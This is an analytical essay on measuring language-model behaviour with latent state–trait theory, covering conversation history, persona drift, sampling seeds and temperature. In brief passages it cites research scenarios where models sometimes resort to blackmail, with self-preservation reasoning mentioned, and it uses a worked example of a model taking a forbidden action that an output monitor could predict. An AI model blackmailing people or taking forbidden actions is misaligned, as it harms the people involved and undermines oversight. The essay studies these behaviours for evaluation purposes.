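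In the politeness example without the compliment, the trait-state-occasion model gives a trait of 50 and a deviation of −1 at turn 4. Under the revised definitions, the trait at turn 4 is 49 and the state residual is 0. Both give an expected score of 49. *On the Definition of Latent-State-Trait Models With Autoregressive Effects* reconciles the two approaches with a version of the older model that satisfies the revised theory if situational effects can change a person's dispositions at a particular time.

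Another version lets the whole state carry over, including the trait. The two versions are equivalent if the weight of the initial trait may vary between occasions. With β = 0.5, half of the trait's influence at turn 2 comes through the state at turn 1, so only the other half has to come directly from the trait. A good fit to one version therefore can't show that the other is wrong.

The choice of definition affects the coefficients. In the item with variances of 5, 3 and 2, the 0.75 of variance that comes from earlier turns counts as state under the older definition and as trait under the revised one. Switching to the revised definition therefore raises consistency from 0.50 to about 0.58 and lowers occasion specificity from 0.30 to about 0.23. A tester who reports a conversation's consistency should say which definition they used.

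### One conversation or 120 separate calls

Testers can give a model a questionnaire by asking each item in a separate call with no history, or by asking all the items in one conversation, where the model sees its earlier answers. The score sheets look the same, but agreement between items means something different in each case.

A model might answer its first item at random and then repeat that answer for every later item in the conversation. Over many runs, its answers to different items would correlate perfectly if the tester asked all the items in one conversation, and not at all if the tester asked each item in its own conversation. The perfect correlation would look like a very reliable trait. A shared conversation may violate the theory's independence assumption, which separate calls satisfy.

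Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, compared the two designs, separate calls and one conversation, on seven models using a 120-item personality questionnaire. They ran each condition three times, varying one thing, such as the order of the answer options, and counted the items that got the same score in all three runs. When the option order varied, GPT-4-Turbo gave identical scores on 45 percent of items in separate calls and 91 percent in one conversation. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share rose from 12 to 59 percent. When the instruction varied, however, conversation history lowered GPT-4-Turbo's share from 53 to 33 percent.

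Sandhan and colleagues attribute the gains to in-context learning, meaning that the model treats its earlier answers as examples to follow. That makes the gains weak evidence of a steadier disposition. The personality profiles also changed between the two designs, most for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, so a tester can't treat the shared conversation as just a less noisy version of the separate calls.

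The researchers have some evidence for using a shared conversation. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo to play 32 fictional characters and compared the scores with human ratings of those characters. With a shared conversation, the average error fell from 6.9 to 6.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.7 to 6.4 for GPT-4-Turbo. Random answers had an error of 8.2, so most of the error remained in either design.

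Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, measured the effect of history more directly. They asked open models 71 personality questions one by one in the same conversation, and repeated this with 250 random question orders. In the main experiments they set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked its most probable token. Nearly all variation in the answers to a given question must then come from the questions and answers before it. Even for models with over 400 billion parameters, the answers had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The order would have had no effect if each question had been asked in a separate call.

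In another experiment, Tosato and colleagues reworded the questions and compared answers with and without history. History made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. This difference by size may explain why *CAPE* found mostly gains in consistency. Its smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, became less consistent with history when the researchers varied the temperature or the instruction. *CAPE* also kept the question order the same across runs, which removed the source of variation that Tosato and colleagues studied most. Four large models are too few to establish a size threshold, and both studies used models that are now well behind the best.

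In latent state–trait terms, Tosato and colleagues found that conversation history affects the state, which is compatible with a stable trait. This is a narrower conclusion than their suggestion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behavior. Whether a standard deviation of 0.3 (a variance of 0.09) is large depends on how much the models differ from one another and how much people would vary under the same 250 orders.

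Asking each item in its own copy of one conversation, as Kovač and colleagues did, lets the items share a situation without influencing one another.

### Steady across conversations, drifting within them

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues studied both kinds of stability with their ADHD personas. In the first experiment's 3,473 separate conversations, each model described a working day and then rated itself. The persona accounted for 92 percent of the variance in self-ratings. About 7 percent was residual, which includes differences between conversations under identical conditions. For observers' ratings, the figures were 90 and 7 percent.

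Each conversation contributed one total score, so the 7 percent combines the latent state with error. A model may have written about a chaotic day and rated itself accordingly, or it may have answered a few items carelessly. The researchers could have separated the state from the error by giving another questionnaire in a second copy of each conversation.

In the second experiment, self-ratings stayed level, while observers' ratings of the stronger personas fell. The analysis attributed none of the variance in self-ratings to the turn, and only 1.3 percent of the variance in observers' ratings. The 1.3 percent understates the drift because the turn term represents only change common to all conditions. Observers' ratings rose slightly for personas with few signs of ADHD and for models without a persona, which partly cancelled the fall in the average. The rest of the drift went into other terms,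 mainly the residual.

The personas also became less uniform. For strong signs, the standard deviation of observers' ratings rose from 2.5 to 3.9. Carry-over would produce this pattern, because all conversations with the same model and prompt start from the same point and small differences then accumulate. But the personas faded at different rates across the seven models, which increases the spread even without carry-over within a conversation.

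The observers were language models. Five psychologists also rated 20 of the texts from the first experiment, and their ratings agreed closely with the models' ratings, at 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The long conversations had no such check, and agreement among the three model observers fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Models without any persona rated themselves 14.7 out of 36 on average, while observers of their texts gave them 2.2, so a steady self-rating may be weak evidence of what a model does.

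Some of the same researchers then ran a similar study, *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026). They based personas on five published cases and used a questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. In separate conversations, the standard deviation was only 2 to 4 percent of the mean for five of six models. For 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score.

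But differences between the five patients explained only 14 percent of the variance in total scores, compared with 49 percent for the choice of model. The patients' published scores range from 2.64 to 5.25, whereas the models' average scores for them ranged only from 4.92 to 5.48. If each patient is treated as the person being measured, variation between conversations is low, but so is consistency. Such personas are "stable" in that their scores vary little, partly because the scores are near the top of the scale, but this stability doesn't show how well the scores distinguish one patient from another.

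The second experiment used nine scripted questions in three blocks, about a Friday night, a corporate lunch and daily eating. Five models filled in the questionnaire after each block. Four models' scores rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points between the first and last questionnaires. GPT OSS's score fell by 0.09, which could be chance. The increases are small on a six-point range, but the larger ones are about as big as the usual standard deviation between runs, roughly 0.2.

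This drift is harder to dismiss than the fading of the ADHD personas because the researchers shuffled the three blocks in every run, which rules out topic order as the cause of the average increase. Most of the increase was in items on dietary restraint, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 4.90 to 5.63. Its score for concern about body shape started at 5.91 and had almost no room to rise, so the questionnaire may have missed some drift.

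Observers rated each block separately, and their ratings rose along with the self-ratings for Gemini and DeepSeek but fell for GPT 5.4. The self-ratings moved further from the patients' published scores, so a longer conversation made most of these personas more extreme. Together with the ADHD results, this is evidence against a general rule that personas fade toward an average. The direction of change seems to depend on the persona, the topic and the measure.

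How to classify the drift depends on what the claim is about. If it is about a model with a given persona, the drift is reversible, because a new conversation restores the starting point. But for a trainee therapist 40 minutes into a session with a simulated patient, the patient has changed, because resetting the conversation would mean losing the session.

### Copies that differ in one turn

A tester can continue a saved conversation both with and without an insult, but a human study can't observe the same person both ways. For example, the tester makes 100 copies of the conversation at turn 10, adds an insult to half of them and a neutral remark to the rest, and continues all of them with the same user messages. If the average politeness of the two halves differs by 8 points at first, then by 4, 2 and 1, β is 0.5. This estimates carry-over as a causal effect and requires only one model.

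Unchanged copies are useful too. In the invented study with no trait, the variance among the latent states of copies from one conversation would be 1.5 after one turn and 7.0 after ten. The variance between unrelated conversations is 8, so by the tenth turn the shared past would have little effect. In the study with a real trait, the variance among copies would never exceed 3, however long they ran, because they would all keep the same persona's trait.

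An experiment in *CAPE* comes close to this design. Sandhan and colleagues falsified the history so that the model appeared to have chosen the neutral option (c) for every earlier item. Without this change, models chose (c) for only two or three of the 120 items. With the falsified history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose (c) for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

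The researchers conclude that the GPT models also rely on an intrinsic personality and that the other two answer purely from the history. The claim about the GPT models is plausible, although a habit of picking certain letters could explain their resistance to the false history equally well. The claim about the other two goes too far, because an unbroken run of identical answers is unusual, and a model may treat it as a sign of the format the user wants. Replacing a few answers with believable alternatives would more fairly test how much an ordinary answer carries over.

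The choice of user messages after the copy also matters. In a live conversation, an insulted model may reply curtly, which may annoy the user further and make the next message worse, so part of the carry-over comes from the user's reactions. A fixed script, like the nine questions in the eating-disorder study, removes that part and isolates the model's own response to its history, while a simulated user who reacts to each reply keeps it. Running the copies both ways would show how much of the drift comes from the model and how much from its exchange with the user.

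## The sampling seed as state or as error

Identical copies of a saved conversation diverge when continued, even with the same weights, because a random draw picks each token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that can look up an order (probability 0.64), escalate the case (0.20), ask for clarification (0.14) or deny the request (0.02). The software lays these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a number in that range and picks the option where the number falls. The temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.87, and at 2 it falls to 0.45. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token. The seed determines which numbers the software draws.

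By default, the effect of the seed counts as measurement error, because a latent state is defined as the expected score over sampling draws. If a model flatters in 30 percent of rollouts from one context, its latent state there is 0.30, and any difference between a single rollout's score and 0.30 is error.

A seed is also a poor candidate for a situation because it has no content. In the customer-service example, a draw of 0.7 leads the model to escalate the case at a temperature of 1 but to look up the order at a temperature of 0.5. A deadline is the same for any model that faces it, but seed 7 may lead one model to flatter and another to criticize. Giving every model the same seed therefore doesn't put them in the same situation.

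### Where does the occasion begin?

Each sampled token joins the context for the next one, so a sentence the model writes early in a rollout can influence everything after it. For the later tokens, that sentence is as much a part of the context as the system prompt. This conflicts with the default argument's assumption that the situation is complete before sampling starts.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 30 percent of rollouts from one context. If the outcome is 1 when it takes the action and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of a single outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In a quarter of the rollouts, the model happens to write early on that the user just wants the job finished, and the probability of the action rises to 90 percent. In the other three quarters, it is 10 percent. The average is still 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

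If the occasion begins before that sentence, the latent state is 0.30 in every rollout and all of the 0.21 is error. If the occasion includes the sentence, there are two latent states, 0.9 and 0.1, and the variance divides as follows:

- state: 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.12
- error: 0.25 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.75 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09

The model behaves identically in both cases. Putting still more of the rollout into the situation can only move more variance from error to state:

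| Text that counts as the situation | State variance | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| The starting context only | 0 | 0.21 |
| The starting context and the early sentence | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Everything up to the model's final decision | 0.21 | 0 |

The last row is mathematically correct but useless, because it predicts the action from the decision to take it. A company deciding whether to deploy the model should use the first row, because it can't know which sentence will come up. The second row suits someone building a monitor, which is software that reads an agent's output as the agent works and can stop it. A monitor that detects the early sentence can use that 0.12 of the variance to predict the action.

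### Do early sentences matter this much?

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three coding models ten times on each of 500 programming tasks under each combination of two scaffolds and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1 percent of the text. In one pair, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in the first run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the second. The first run then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole folder and succeeded.

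The researchers see the difference in phrasing as the start of a cascade. That is plausible, but two runs can't show that the phrase decided the outcome, because many later tokens could also have been sampled differently. To find out, a tester would have to restart many runs just after each phrase and compare the success rates.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of resampling to scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone. A tester therefore shouldn't treat a rollout as a different situation because it contains a striking sentence, unless that sentence changes the probability of what follows.

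Longer stretches of reasoning can have a large effect on which action a model chooses. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the first 10, 50 or 90 percent of the reasoning from another decision that ended in a different action. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action from the decision that supplied the prompt. But a model would rarely write that reasoning after that prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary rollouts from one prompt differ. Macar and colleagues found that inserting text from outside the model's own distribution had small and unstable effects compared with resampling, which is another reason to prefer resampling here.

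### One rollout or separate calls

A study's design determines where the occasion begins, even if the tester never thinks about it. In the invented study of office agents, the seed's variance moved from error to state when both behaviors came from one rollout. The early sentences of a rollout can produce this effect because both scores share them, while scores from separate calls share only the starting context.

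Suppose the invented model has two chances to take a forbidden action in each rollout, both with the probabilities given above. The two outcomes correlate at 0.12/0.21, or 0.57, if they come from the same rollout, and not at all if they come from separate ones.

The design also affects how much averaging helps. With ten such chances in one rollout, the average outcome has a variance of 0.12 + 0.09/10 = 0.129. With one chance in each of ten rollouts, the variance is 0.21/10 = 0.021, about a sixth as large. The ten chances in one rollout would look like a more reliable test because their outcomes agree with one another, but they would estimate the 30 percent much less precisely.

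The same applies to questionnaire items in one conversation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) treats agreement among the items as merely a property of the conversation if superficial features of the prompt drove the first reply. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends repeating the complete questionnaire in independent sessions. This shows how much the total score varies from run to run, but not whether the items would agree if each were asked in a separate call.

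### How large is the noise?

The share of variance that comes from sampling depends heavily on the task and the design, as the gap between originality and fluency in the creativity study showed.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice, signaling the user's race or gender with a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. The kind of cue mattered more than the group it signaled. A cue's effects on a model's answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users when the kind of cue was the same, but at only about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group.

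To test whether chance could explain the differences between cues, Tonneau and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same 150 prompts per task five times under each of eight conditions, one of them without a cue. The average recommended salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 across the conditions, a spread about 18 times the largest standard deviation between runs, which was $676. The ratio was about 16 for medical advice and about 5 for legal advice.

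So chance doesn't explain the effects of the cues. But the $676 is the noise in an average of 150 answers. The noise in a single answer is √150 times larger, or up to about $8,300. That is not far below the range between conditions, so someone who asks for salary advice once can't tell whether a low figure was caused by a cue or by random sampling. The ratios also compare a standard deviation with a range, and the range of eight values is typically almost three times their standard deviation.

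Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, separated the variation due to seeds, prompts and models. They gave 12 models ten questions from an international survey of values, on topics such as national pride and the importance of God. For each model and question, they calculated the standard deviation of the answers over ten seeds with one prompt, and over 30 prompts that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. They added these two figures and divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question combinations they could score. They describe the seed's contribution as generally modest, so most of the noise came from the prompts.

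When the ratio is 1, a single answer still carries some information about a model, though too little to locate it on a map of cultures. The ratio adds standard deviations, but when sources of noise are independent, their variances add. Suppose the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1, and the seed and the prompt each contribute 0.5. The ratio is then 1, but the noise variance is only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If every model were this noisy, a single answer would have a consistency of 1/1.5, or 0.67. If all the noise came from one source, consistency would be 0.5.

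Among the hosted models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had zero seed variation on every question, but only because the researchers had no seed to vary and used deterministic settings. The zero therefore doesn't measure how much the model varies in ordinary use. The two GPT models ran at their default temperatures throughout, so their prompt variation also includes some sampling noise.

Sampling noise can account for much more of the variance in agents that work through many steps. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the tasks with one scaffold. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts and 15.5 percent in all five, so results were mixed on about 37 percent. Its overall score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across ten runs. Over 500 tasks, this implies an average within-task variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11, which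 is half of the total variance of 0.23. If each task counts as an occasion, about half of the variance in this agent's results is error, though ten runs give only a rough estimate of that share.

### What temperature 0 does and does not fix

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most sampling noise, but it doesn't make a model steadier across contexts. Nguyen and Ahmad ran the open models at temperature 0 when they varied the prompt. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on their cultural map, about the distance between some countries on the map.

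Temperature 0 can even make a model look less steady. Suppose a single token determines whether a hypothetical model flatters, and the probability of flattery is 49 percent in half of the contexts and 51 percent in the other half. At temperature 1, the latent states are almost equal, so nearly all of the 0.25 variance is error. At temperature 0, the model never flatters in the first half and always does in the second, so all of the variance is state variance. Changing the temperature alone raises occasion specificity from almost 0 to 1.

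The setting can also hide behavior. In the earlier example, the model took the forbidden action in 30 percent of rollouts, mostly after an early sentence that appeared in a quarter of them. If the software always takes the more probable option, it may never produce that sentence or the action, and the tester will then record a rate of zero no matter how many runs they do. More generally, Lin writes in *From Prompts to Constructs* that the settings with the highest retest reliability may be the least representative of ordinary use.

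The effect of temperature depends on the model. With another scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4 percent at 0. Devstral-2, also a coding model, solved 63.5 percent at a temperature of 0.2 and 63.8 percent at 0. A tester who wants to predict how a model behaves in use should therefore test it at the temperature its users will run it at, and run more rollouts to average out the noise.

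Researchers sometimes can't set the temperature at all. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's own service rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, while an intermediary service accepts the same request but the setting has no effect. DeepSeek's R1 also accepts the setting, again with no effect. Two identical requests at temperature 0 produced the same correct answer by different derivations. "Temperature 0" in a methods section may therefore describe what the researchers requested rather than how the model ran.

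Even when the service applies the setting, the output can vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. A hosted service processes several users' requests together, and the grouping can change that order. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) adds that a service may reuse stored results for the beginning of a prompt, which changes how it calculates the rest. The paper cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

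The effect of rounding is usually tiny. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's token probabilities fluctuated over two weeks even though the prompt was always the single letter "x". According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such fluctuations matter for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and are negligible near 0 and 1. A short answer may contain no tokens in that middle range. A long agent run contains many, and a different token at any of these points changes the context for everything after it.

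This may be why temperature 0 helped so little in the coding study. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference between two runs moved from token 5 to token 56, but the runs still diverged. The standard deviation between runs did not fall in any of the six combinations of model and scaffold.

A tester who can't observe the servers will normally count this leftover variation as error. But busy servers may affect all the calls made in the same hour, as the daily rhythms in GPT-4o's physics scores suggest. The indicators from that hour would then share the effect, and it would appear as state in the analysis.

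### Error counted as state

Researchers can also mistake error for state when they study people. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) built a data set called Chameleon from posts by 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts per user, from three different forums. They extracted psychological features from each post by counting words from emotion dictionaries and similar lists, and separately by having GPT-4o look for patterns. GPT-4o then used each set of features to answer questionnaires as if it were the post's author, which gave scores on 26 scales, from extraversion to attitudes toward gambling.

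Differences between people accounted for 26 percent of the variance with the word counts and 28 percent with the patterns. Harry and colleagues call the remaining 72 to 74 percent occasion specificity and conclude that state outweighs trait.

In latent state–trait theory, however, occasion specificity excludes error. With one post per user in each forum, the non-trait variance contains both state and error, and the researchers' formula estimates the two together. If the trait share is 0.27, the state share would be 0.63 with a reliability of 0.9, but only 0.23, less than the trait share, with a reliability of 0.5.

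Harry and colleagues argue that noise is not the explanation. The share due to differences between people is nearly the same on all 26 scales, but they would expect pure noise to make it vary more. The share is also nearly the same for both extraction methods, and the scores differ between forums in ways that fit earlier research.

The agreement across scales is weak evidence, because GPT-4o answered all the questionnaires about the same short posts and may have made errors of similar size on each questionnaire. Two methods can contain equal amounts of noise without agreeing about any particular post. The sensible differences between forums are better evidence that some of the state variance is real, but they don't show how much. When the researchers subtracted each forum's average from the scores, the share of variance due to differences between people barely changed, from 27.3 to 26.6 percent,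 so general differences between forums probably explain little of the other 73 percent.

The two methods also agreed very poorly. Across posts, their scores on the same scale correlated at 0.06 on average and never above 0.12. Harry and colleagues attribute this to different calibration, and point out that the two methods' profiles of 26 scores for the same post correlated at 0.71 on average. But a difference in calibration doesn't lower a correlation, just as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit correlate perfectly. With a correlation of 0.06, a post that gets a high neuroticism score from one method is hardly more likely than any other post to get a high one from the other.

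The two methods' profiles may be similar simply because almost every post scores higher on benevolence than on gambling, which would make the profiles of any two posts look alike. The researchers could check this by comparing one method's profile of a post with the other method's profile of a different post.

If the two methods count as two indicators of the same occasion, the correlation of 0.06 estimates the reliability of a single score, and far less than 72 percent of the variance could be state. That estimate may be too low, because one bad method would lower the correlation even if the other was good. But the trait share is also uncertain. Harry and Feng scored what appears to be the same set of posts in a different way and attributed only about 1 percent of the variance to differences between people.

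A better design would split each post in half and have GPT-4o score the halves in separate calls. The two scores would share the author and the author's situation but not the model's random draws, so their covariance would separate the state from much of the error.
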